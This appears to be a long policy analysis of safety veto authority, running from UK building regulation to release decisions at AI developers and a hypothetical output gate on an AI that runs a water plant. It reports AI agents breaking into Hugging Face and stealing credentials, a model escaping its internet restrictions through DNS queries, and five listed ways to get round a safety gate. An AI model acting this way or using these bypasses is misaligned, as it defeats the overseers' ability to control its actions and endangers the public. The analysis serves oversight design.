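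The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. The RICS Built Environment Journal reported that in August 2025 the median wait for a new building was 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39% of applications. By 1 October, the regulator had yet to decide 152 applications for new buildings and 253 for *remediation*, mainly the replacement of dangerous cladding. These applications covered about 56,000 homes, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025).

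Both sides contributed to the delay. Some applications lacked basic details about the design, which the regulator needed before it could approve a tower. But Housing Today also said the regulator's system of assembling a team of specialists for each application was failing, and a huge backlog had built up under it.

The building industry argued that the delays were holding up homes the country needed. In December 2025, a House of Lords committee agreed that the delays could threaten the government's target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029. It called them "unacceptable", according to Property Industry Eye's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*. Insurers have also complained about the delays. Simmons (2026), in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims*, argued that slow approvals prolong rebuilding after a loss and increase the cost of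 lost rent and temporary housing.

Residents had a stronger case, although they also had the most to lose from careless approvals. When the regulator delays the removal of dangerous cladding, people go on living with the danger, and the Lords committee found that leaseholders' costs rise as well. The remediation applications waiting in October 2025 covered 22,304 homes. If each application took 34 weeks instead of eight, the delay would add half a year of exposure per home, or about 11,000 years in total. The regulator still has to check these projects, since a bad repair can leave the danger in place, but delaying them does much more harm than delaying a new building that nobody lives in yet.

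The rules on urgent work had a similar fault. Builders can make emergency repairs without prior approval, but replacing a broken fire alarm or sprinkler system may not count as a repair. According to Mondaq's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate*, such work can need a full gateway 2 application. Residents may then have to rely for longer on a *waking watch*, in which staff patrol the building looking for fires.

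The regulator's delays explain only part of the cladding problem. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reported that the government was monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible work, 12% more than in January. The regulator had about 280 remediation schemes waiting, about 6% of that number. Most of the other blocks were at another stage or not tall enough to need its approval.

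### Faster decisions and more approvals

In August 2025 the regulator gave new-build applications to an Innovation Unit that replaced the old team system. It also began to use "approval with requirements" more often, which lets a project go ahead subject to conditions. It later gave large developers their own account managers and published guidance on cladding applications. In January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety agency, and became a separate body. The move did not add to its legal powers (Thomson Snell & Passmore, *Building Safety Act 2022*, 2026). Since September the government has exempted some minor telecoms work from the approval procedure and consulted on widening the exception for urgent repairs.

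| | August 2025 | August 2026 | Statutory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait, new buildings | 43 weeks | 22 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Approval rate, new buildings | 39% | 91% | None |

Approvals for new buildings still take much longer than the law allows, and those for remediation were even slower in August 2026, at a median of 34 weeks. The regulator's chair, Andy Roe, said in Urban Living News' *Gateway 2 approvals move closer to 12-week target, says BSR* that approvals now typically took 13 to 15 weeks. Both figures could be accurate. The median includes old applications that the regulator has only just cleared, which makes current performance look worse than it is. But if Roe counted only recent applications that already had a decision, his figure leaves out slow ones still waiting.

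The rise in approvals is harder to interpret. Across all types of application, the regulator approved 73% of the 272 it decided in the period to 24 November 2025, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025). In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, it decided 403 and approved about nine in ten, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, and its staff now hold workshops with them. Conditional approvals also let the regulator accept designs it would once have refused. It may also have become less strict, but the published rates don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

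The rates also depend on what the regulator counts. For the 12 weeks to 29 March 2026, it reported that the Innovation Unit had approved 19 of 31 applications (61%), excluding invalid and withdrawn ones. A table from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) lists 43 decisions by the unit over almost the same period. If the other 12 were invalid or withdrawn, the unit approved 44% of the applications it dealt with.

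The regulator also set a minimum approval rate of 65% for cladding work by the end of 2026. Staff can meet such a target by helping applicants improve their designs or by approving doubtful ones. The rate had reached 85% by June (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data July 2026*, 2026), so the target probably put little pressure on anyone by then. A target for how quickly staff identify faults in an application would give them no reason to favour approval.

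So far the regulator has avoided the kind of collapse seen in the MIT simulation, where help arrived after the authority had lost its credibility. The government reorganised the regulator and let it keep its veto over major work. At the end of October it still had 1,687 live applications, which would take about 50 weeks to decide at the latest rate, even if no more arrived.

Gateway 3 results should eventually show whether the faster reviews were good enough, but the early ones show little. The Building Safety Regulator approved 31 gateway 3 applications and rejected 11 as invalid in the 12 weeks to 1 November, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). The first cases have mostly involved internal refurbishment, and the towers the regulator approved this year will take years to build. The regulator could find out sooner by having outside engineers recheck a random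 sample of its approved designs, as inspectors did with auditors' readings in Gujarat.

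## Who can stop a model at an AI developer

In England, a builder may not start a high-rise block of flats until the Building Safety Regulator approves the design. An AI developer in the United States needs no government approval to release a model, so the decision depends on each company's own arrangements.

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a group of senior staff advises on the risks of a new model and the chief executive decides whether to release it. A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt the release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the decision to its chief executive and a safety official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. An outside trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on councils of its own staff.

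| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff and outside experts | AGI Safety Council |
| Who decides | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils and management |
| Who else can veto a release | Safety and Security Committee | Nobody explicitly, though the board could instruct the chief executive | Nobody outside the company |
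| Who appoints and pays them | The company appoints and employs the advisers; the foundation's board appoints the committee | The company employs the officer; a trust appoints four of seven directors | Google |
| Who can overrule them | The company's board, whose members the foundation can remove | The board | Google's senior management and Alphabet's board |

The entries for Anthropic's officer are based on the policy it adopted in October 2024, and those for Google DeepMind are based on the Frontier Safety Framework it revised in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils review the plan for dealing with the risk when a model nears a dangerous capability. In 2025 the laboratory's chief operating officer co-chaired one of these councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council. A chief operating officer is normally responsible for keeping products on schedule, so that council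 was not fully independent of those who own the schedule. The councils do not routinely publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often they refuse approval.

### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the *High* threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the *Critical* threshold when it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

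OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman. He or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework.

OpenAI's group has good access to information but little other independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and sets the budget for safety work. At NASA, a technical authority can stop a safety waiver by declining to sign it, but if OpenAI's group declines to recommend a release, Altman can still go ahead.

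Leadership also controls the requirements, because the group can only recommend changes to the framework. One provision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

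OpenAI's Astra model tested this arrangement in 2026. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because Astra might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its training, restarted its largest training run ten days later and then classed Astra as Critical. It had still not updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

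OpenAI did add safeguards, including monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. But it was writing the standard for a Critical model while deciding whether Astra met it. The Columbia investigators had criticised the shuttle programme for holding both powers.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the framework. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it makes outside testing optional and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. It is broader in one respect, since it counts an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars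 of damage. But the newer document adds no decision-maker. It bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and refers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI governs releases, which leaves the final decision with Altman.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 and made it an oversight committee of the board that September. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had resolved the safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that the committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model.

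The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the foundation, outside the company, and commits OpenAI to giving it a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

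The right to refuse a model that has passed every threshold is valuable because nobody can write a threshold for a danger they have not foreseen. With this right, the committee does not have to accept the defence that no written criterion applied, which Lawrence Mulloy gave after the Challenger disaster.

On safety and security matters, the memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so directors can still consider what the public loses when a useful model arrives late, and the requirement need not lead them to block everything.

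However, most of the people who apply this rule have two roles. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the committee's other members did too. They have to ignore revenue when doing committee work but care about it as company directors. Two new directors also ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quoted Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, on the overlap: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

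The two states gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Two such directors could not outvote the rest of the foundation's board if the others wanted to narrow the committee's authority. The foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before making a material change, but the memorandum does not require his consent.

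The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had held up other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The delays show that the committee is more than a formality. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee or that the delays caused little disruption. It would be a better test if the committee blocked a flagship model that Altman wanted to launch, but no such case is publicly known.

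The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. NASA's headquarters safety office had a similar weakness before the Columbia accident. OpenAI's foundation could fix the committee's weakness, because the memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs. The foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

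OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checks that begin well before release. Researchers first train and test a model in closed environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

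These reviews cover the period when a model can already do damage but nobody has yet asked to release it. But OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so the company could make some of them without involving either body.

### Anthropic's officer, trust and pledge

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2024 version required both the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve training and release decisions. On paper, this gave the officer more power than OpenAI's advisers have. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post that October, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had a large personal interest in the models he was checking.

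The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the schedule. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees and, when the company went public on 19 November 2026, kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

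The trust could therefore stop a model only indirectly. The trustees would have to persuade or replace their four directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss Amodei. This might work in a dispute that lasted for months, but it would be much harder if the trustees first heard about the problem a week before the release.

OpenAI's board removed CEO Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dispute was about trust and not AI safety, so the episode did not directly test a safety veto. But it showed that employees and investors can reverse a decision the board has the legal right to make.

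Anthropic had also tried to bind itself by promising to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and no longer promised to pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, since pausing alone might put a less careful company in front. But Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The exception therefore applies in most situations where keeping the promise would hurt the company, which is the commitment problem Kydland and Prescott described.

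Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced that it would start training its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It used the extra time to move engineers onto safety projects and build computer systems that would make its models harder to steal.

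Amodei owned the schedule and still said no, which counts against the simplest version of the incentive argument, that the person responsible for delivery always wants to proceed. The delay may also have hurt him less than expected. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news could have moved them. But Anthropic will also judge in January whether it has made enough progress, and its competitors have kept going in the meantime. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to his proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

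### When nobody asked the people who could refuse

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later acknowledged it.

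Something similar happened on a larger scale in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, the staff responding to incidents linked suspicious activity to these tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring software on the tests and realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

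It is not publicly known whether Kolter's committee had heard about the earlier incidents. Its power to halt releases would not have helped, because nobody was proposing to release these models. The committee's authority also covers development, but it cannot intervene in a test if nobody tells it what is going wrong. The officials who could have stopped Challenger's countdown in 1986 faced the same problem, because they did not know that engineers had objected to the launch.

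The teams running the OpenAI tests and their managers were probably the people who could have stopped them. Those teams had a reason to finish, and pausing would have been a small loss compared with the consequences of continuing. OpenAI's later behaviour suggests it learned from this. On 20 September a model in training got around a restriction on internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

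### GPT-6.1 Astra

A week after that incident, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions.

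OpenAI gave up a release after people in the company objected, a better outcome than Thiokol's engineers achieved in 1986. But OpenAI has not said publicly who made the formal decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, that decision belonged to Altman, who also owned the schedule.

The timing made it unusually easy to refuse. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes delay a major product for safety reasons, but it doesn't show whether Jain's team would have prevailed if the chief executive had disagreed with them and the company had been under less public scrutiny.

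### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has no model release schedule to meet, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also complained that OpenAI had not answered his office's detailed questions.

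Bonta referred to 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these were cases in which OpenAI itself had reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks. The number is a poor way to compare OpenAI with its rivals, because a company that reports its failures honestly can look worse in court than one that does not look for them.

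OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems. But his argument is mainly about fairness, and it does not explain why OpenAI resumed the July tests after its agents had crashed a server.

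Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, for instance if it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. Still, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

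He named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the body that holds the veto may have to explain in court how it has used that power. No court has yet ruled on the claims. A lawsuit can restrain a developer in future, but this one came four months after the attack.

### Outsiders with access but no veto

During 2026, AI developers gave outsiders more access to their systems and more freedom to publish what they found, but almost no power to stop a model.

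On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four *embedded assessors*, independent organisations whose staff work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine how models work internally during training. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, and talk to the researchers.

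Apollo's terms are known in the most detail. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers would not learn what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also exclude the kind of evidence that mattered most at Thiokol and Boeing, where engineers had doubts they could not prove.

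Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Thezvi welcomed the new agreements but argued that they fall short of that promise, because each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs. OpenAI also chose its own assessors, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the reforms. The four assessors have good reputations to protect, which the Gujarat auditors may not have had, but they know that OpenAI can decide whether to invite them back.

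Anthropic has given METR access too. A few weeks before Amodei announced his delay, METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate may have influenced him, but he did not say so. An assessor without a veto depends on influencing the people who make the decision.

OpenAI said the embedded assessments would also help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026. It calls for outside auditors to assess the companies' safety controls. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who finds a serious fault has no legal power to block a model's release.

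The European Commission has more authority. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, demand information from developers, and require them to reduce serious risks. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. However, developers do not need its permission to release a model, so it will usually be trying to remove a product that people already use. Its order would cover only the European market, and a recall would do little if the model was already publicly available to download.

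### Amodei's proposals for a legal block

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and to place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. He also proposed blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, which would give somebody outside the company a veto.

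Amodei also wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. This proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days, except for safety research.

The two proposals place the burden of proof differently. If a developer must show that its safeguards match its model's capabilities, weak evidence keeps the model out of use. With a waiting period, the developer can put the model into use when the period ends unless the agency finds a reason to extend it. An agency with few staff could easily reach day 90 with its questions unanswered, and then face the same choice as FDA drug reviewers who still have doubts at a deadline. Requiring the developer to answer the agency's questions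 before the period can end would reduce this problem.

### Should an outsider hold the veto?

The main argument for an outside veto is that a developer would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $2 billion. An accident would do $400 billion of damage, but the courts could make the company pay no more than $40 billion. A company that looks after its own interests will proceed when the risk of an accident is below 2/40, or 5%. If the delay costs the public no more than it costs the company, the threshold should be 2/400, or 0.5%. An internal safety officer who is perfectly loyal to the company would also use the 5% threshold. Giving the officer a separate budget and boss would not change this unless someone also told the officer to count the harm to outsiders, as OpenAI's directors are supposed to do.

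The result depends a lot on how much the public loses from delay. If people would lose $20 billion of benefits by waiting for the model, the right threshold would be 20/400, or 5%, the same as the company's. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that releasing AI broadly also makes society safer, because more people can learn to withstand its dangers. They compared this to making driving safer with better roads and seat belts. Their argument is plausible for problems that appear gradually among ordinary users, but less convincing for an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

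Competition is a second reason for a legal veto. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's revised policy both allow weaker commitments when rivals are less careful. A legal veto that covered every developer would remove much of that excuse, at least within one country. Amodei's proposals likewise aim to slow all developers enough for safety work to keep up, though he opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

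Foreign developers would not have to wait. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the wait would apply to each new generation of models. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and on safety. It would still be a serious loss to anyone who thinks the lead itself makes the world safer.

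Critics also distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker, and warned that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. A chief executive who decides alone is also a single point of failure, but one who wrongly holds back a model affects only one company, whereas a regulator's mistake could hold up the whole industry.

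The nuclear regulator's recent history supports part of this objection. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of a new AI commission for refusing to approve a model the government wanted. An outside veto would then protect the public from the developer's schedule, but it would not stop a president who wanted the model released sooner.

Adding an outside veto to the company's own checks should let fewer dangerous models through but stop more safe ones, as any second review would. How many safe models it stopped would depend largely on how much the regulator knew. Officials who had to rely on the developer's account could be misled, as the FAA was over the 737 MAX, or could reject safe models because they did not understand them. Embedded assessors could give the regulator some of the knowledge it needed, but only if they were free to pass on what employees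 told them.

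## Placing authority over a gate on AI outputs

Model releases happen a few times a year, so a committee can meet about each one. Once a model is in use, an output gate may decide thousands of cases a day, too many for a technical authority to take part in each decision. The schedule owner also has more ways to put pressure on a gate than on a release committee.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to adjust the pumps and chemical dosing at its treatment plants. The system proposes 10,000 adjustments a day. A gate lets each one take effect only if it meets a specification, which includes a limit of 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water leaving a plant. The operations department has a target for cutting costs, so it is the schedule owner.

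With so many decisions, the risk on each has to be tiny. A launch board that accepts a 0.2% risk on each of five launches a year accepts a total risk of about 1% a year. The water company makes 3.65 million adjustments a year, so to stay within the same total, it would need an average risk of about 1 in 365 million per adjustment. That may be achievable, because most adjustments are harmless, but nobody can tell by judgment whether a particular adjustment meets that standard. Any change to the gate's rules also applies to every later adjustment, whereas each of Lawrence Mulloy's O-ring waivers covered one flight.

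### Fifty hours of appeals a day

Suppose the gate rejects 2% of the adjustments, or 200 a day, and operations appeals every rejection. If each appeal takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a day. A reviewer can probably work carefully for about six hours a day, so the company needs nine on duty. Water plants run all week, so the company would have to employ about thirteen.

These reviewers could also let through a good number of unsafe adjustments. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 daily adjustments are unsafe and the gate stops 19 of them. The other 181 rejections are mistakes, so a good reviewer overturns about nine rejections in ten and may come to expect the gate to be wrong. If reviewers release 5% of the unsafe adjustments they see, about one a day takes effect on appeal, as many as the gate misses. If habit raises that rate to 20%, nearly four a day take effect.

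The technical authority therefore has to control the rules and check only a sample of individual decisions. If 120 of the 200 daily rejections come from one badly written clause, correcting it saves 30 hours of review a day. Trained reviewers outside operations can decide the remaining appeals, and the authority can recheck 30 of those decisions a day. At the 5% error rate, it would find about three wrong releases in twenty working days, enough to show that the reviewers have a problem.

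Sampling works less well on the adjustments the gate accepts. Only about one in 9,800 of those is unsafe, so an authority that checked 50 a day at random would find one roughly every six months. It could learn more by concentrating on adjustments close to a limit. It could also feed known unsafe adjustments into a copy of the gate that isn't connected to the plants, and count how many pass.

### Ways round the gate

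One afternoon the gate rejects a plan that would save money, because it predicts that chlorine could reach 4.2 milligrams per litre. The operations manager has five ways to get the plan through:

- The manager can ask a reviewer to release this one plan.
- The manager can ask for a looser specification, such as a limit of 4.5 milligrams or a higher permitted chance of exceeding 4.
- The gate's world model predicts chlorine levels from assumptions about flow and temperature. If the modellers assume that flow varies less, the predicted peak may fall to 3.9, and the same plan passes.
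- An operator can type the AI's settings into the control panel by hand, or an engineer can give the AI a direct login to the pumps.
- Someone can switch the gate off, or leave it in a test mode that records violations without blocking anything.

A change to the world model is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Releasing one plan leaves an obvious record, and anyone who reads the specification can see a new limit. After a change to the model, the limit in the specification is still 4 milligrams, but the gate may let through thousands of adjustments that it would have stopped before.

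Such a change can also be good engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. They accept that the model need not describe the whole world, and that the level of detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. If operations decides what is adequate, it can replace a cautious assumption with one it considers more realistic. Operations may be right, but the company has still given up some of its safety margin and should treat the change as a waiver.

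An AI system can find a way round a control without anyone asking it to. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the OpenAI model that got round its internet restrictions in September 2026 reached an outside chatbot through DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find internet addresses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. The water company could test its gate the same way, by paying people to try to move a pump without approval and having models try too.

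### Why a proof moves the pressure

Before Challenger's launch, managers and engineers argued about how dangerous cold O-rings were, and the managers won. A gate that relies on formal proof leaves much less room for that argument. Its verifier either finds a proof that the output meets the specification or does not, and an operations manager can't change that result by pointing to the cost of a delay. A separate program can check every step of the proof.

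However, a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so a manager who cannot dispute the verdict has a reason to change the assumptions. If the manager raises the chlorine limit to 4.5 milligrams, the rejected plan can be proved safe. The company can then truthfully tell customers that it has proved every adjustment safe, although it has weakened its definition of "safe". People are also less likely to ask who chose the limit if they trust the proof.

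Managers' complaints will also sometimes be fair, because a gate that never passes anything dangerous has to block some harmless outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. It defines a guardrail as a machine that decides whether a computer may run a given program on a given input. A *sound* guardrail blocks every dangerous program, and a *complete* one blocks only dangerous programs. No algorithm can be both, for any definition of danger that fits some programs' behaviour but not others'. An algorithm that was both would answer, for every program, a question that the paper proves no algorithm can answer in general.

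A finite blacklist cannot be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs and any finite list leaves some out. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) claims that any finite rulebook for approving programs will similarly leave out some safe ones.

These results matter most for AI agents that write and run their own code. They do not rule out a perfect check on a narrow system. If the water company's AI can only choose among a few thousand pump settings, the gate can test every setting against its world model. The gate's answers will then be as good as the model and the specification.

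A gate for more general outputs should block whatever it cannot verify and report the reason. If the verifier finds a way the output could break the specification, operations needs a waiver to proceed. If the verifier runs out of time, operations can ask for more computing time or submit a simpler plan, and nobody has to lower a requirement. If the gate doesn't report which of these happened, staff may loosen the specification when the only problem was a slow calculation.

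### An owner for every decision

Each way around the gate needs someone to decide when it can be used, or people under pressure will use whichever one nobody controls. The water company could divide these decisions as follows, with illustrative time limits.

| Decision | Owner | Approval needed | Expires | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release one rejected output | Review team outside operations | One reviewer, or two if people could be hurt | After 24 hours, or once used | Technical authority |
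| Loosen the specification or a threshold | Technical authority | The authority, and a senior manager who accepts the risk | After 90 days | Chief executive, with the board told |
| Change the world model | Technical authority | The authority, and a modeller who did not make the change | After a year, or when measurements contradict it | Outside specialists, then the chief executive |
| Let work bypass the gate | Security team | Security team and the authority | After 30 days | Chief executive, with the board told |
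| Switch the gate off | Technical authority | The authority and the duty manager, with the AI disconnected first | When the shift ends | None during the shift |

The table follows NASA's rules on who approves a waiver and who accepts its risk. NASA lets work proceed at risk during a dispute, but the company should keep the output blocked, because chlorine can't be removed from water that people have already drunk.

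A gate can also keep waivers from standing unreviewed for years, as many of the shuttle's did. The software can restore the old limit on the 90th day unless the authority has approved a renewal. Operations then has to produce new evidence in time to keep a waiver, and a forgotten one expires automatically.

The authority can also measure the effect a request would have. Suppose operations asks to change the limit to 4.5 milligrams. Engineers can run the last 90 days of proposals, about 900,000, through the gate with the new limit and list those that would newly pass. If there are 5,400, approving the request would be like granting about 60 waivers a day, and the authority can examine a sample of those proposals before deciding.

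Approval of a gate should lapse when the company uses it somewhere new, even if the approval's expiry date has not arrived. A gate can become unsuitable the day after a review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. A case written for plants that draw on a reservoir may not hold for a plant that draws on a river, where the water changes quickly after rain.

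### Signed outputs and who holds the key

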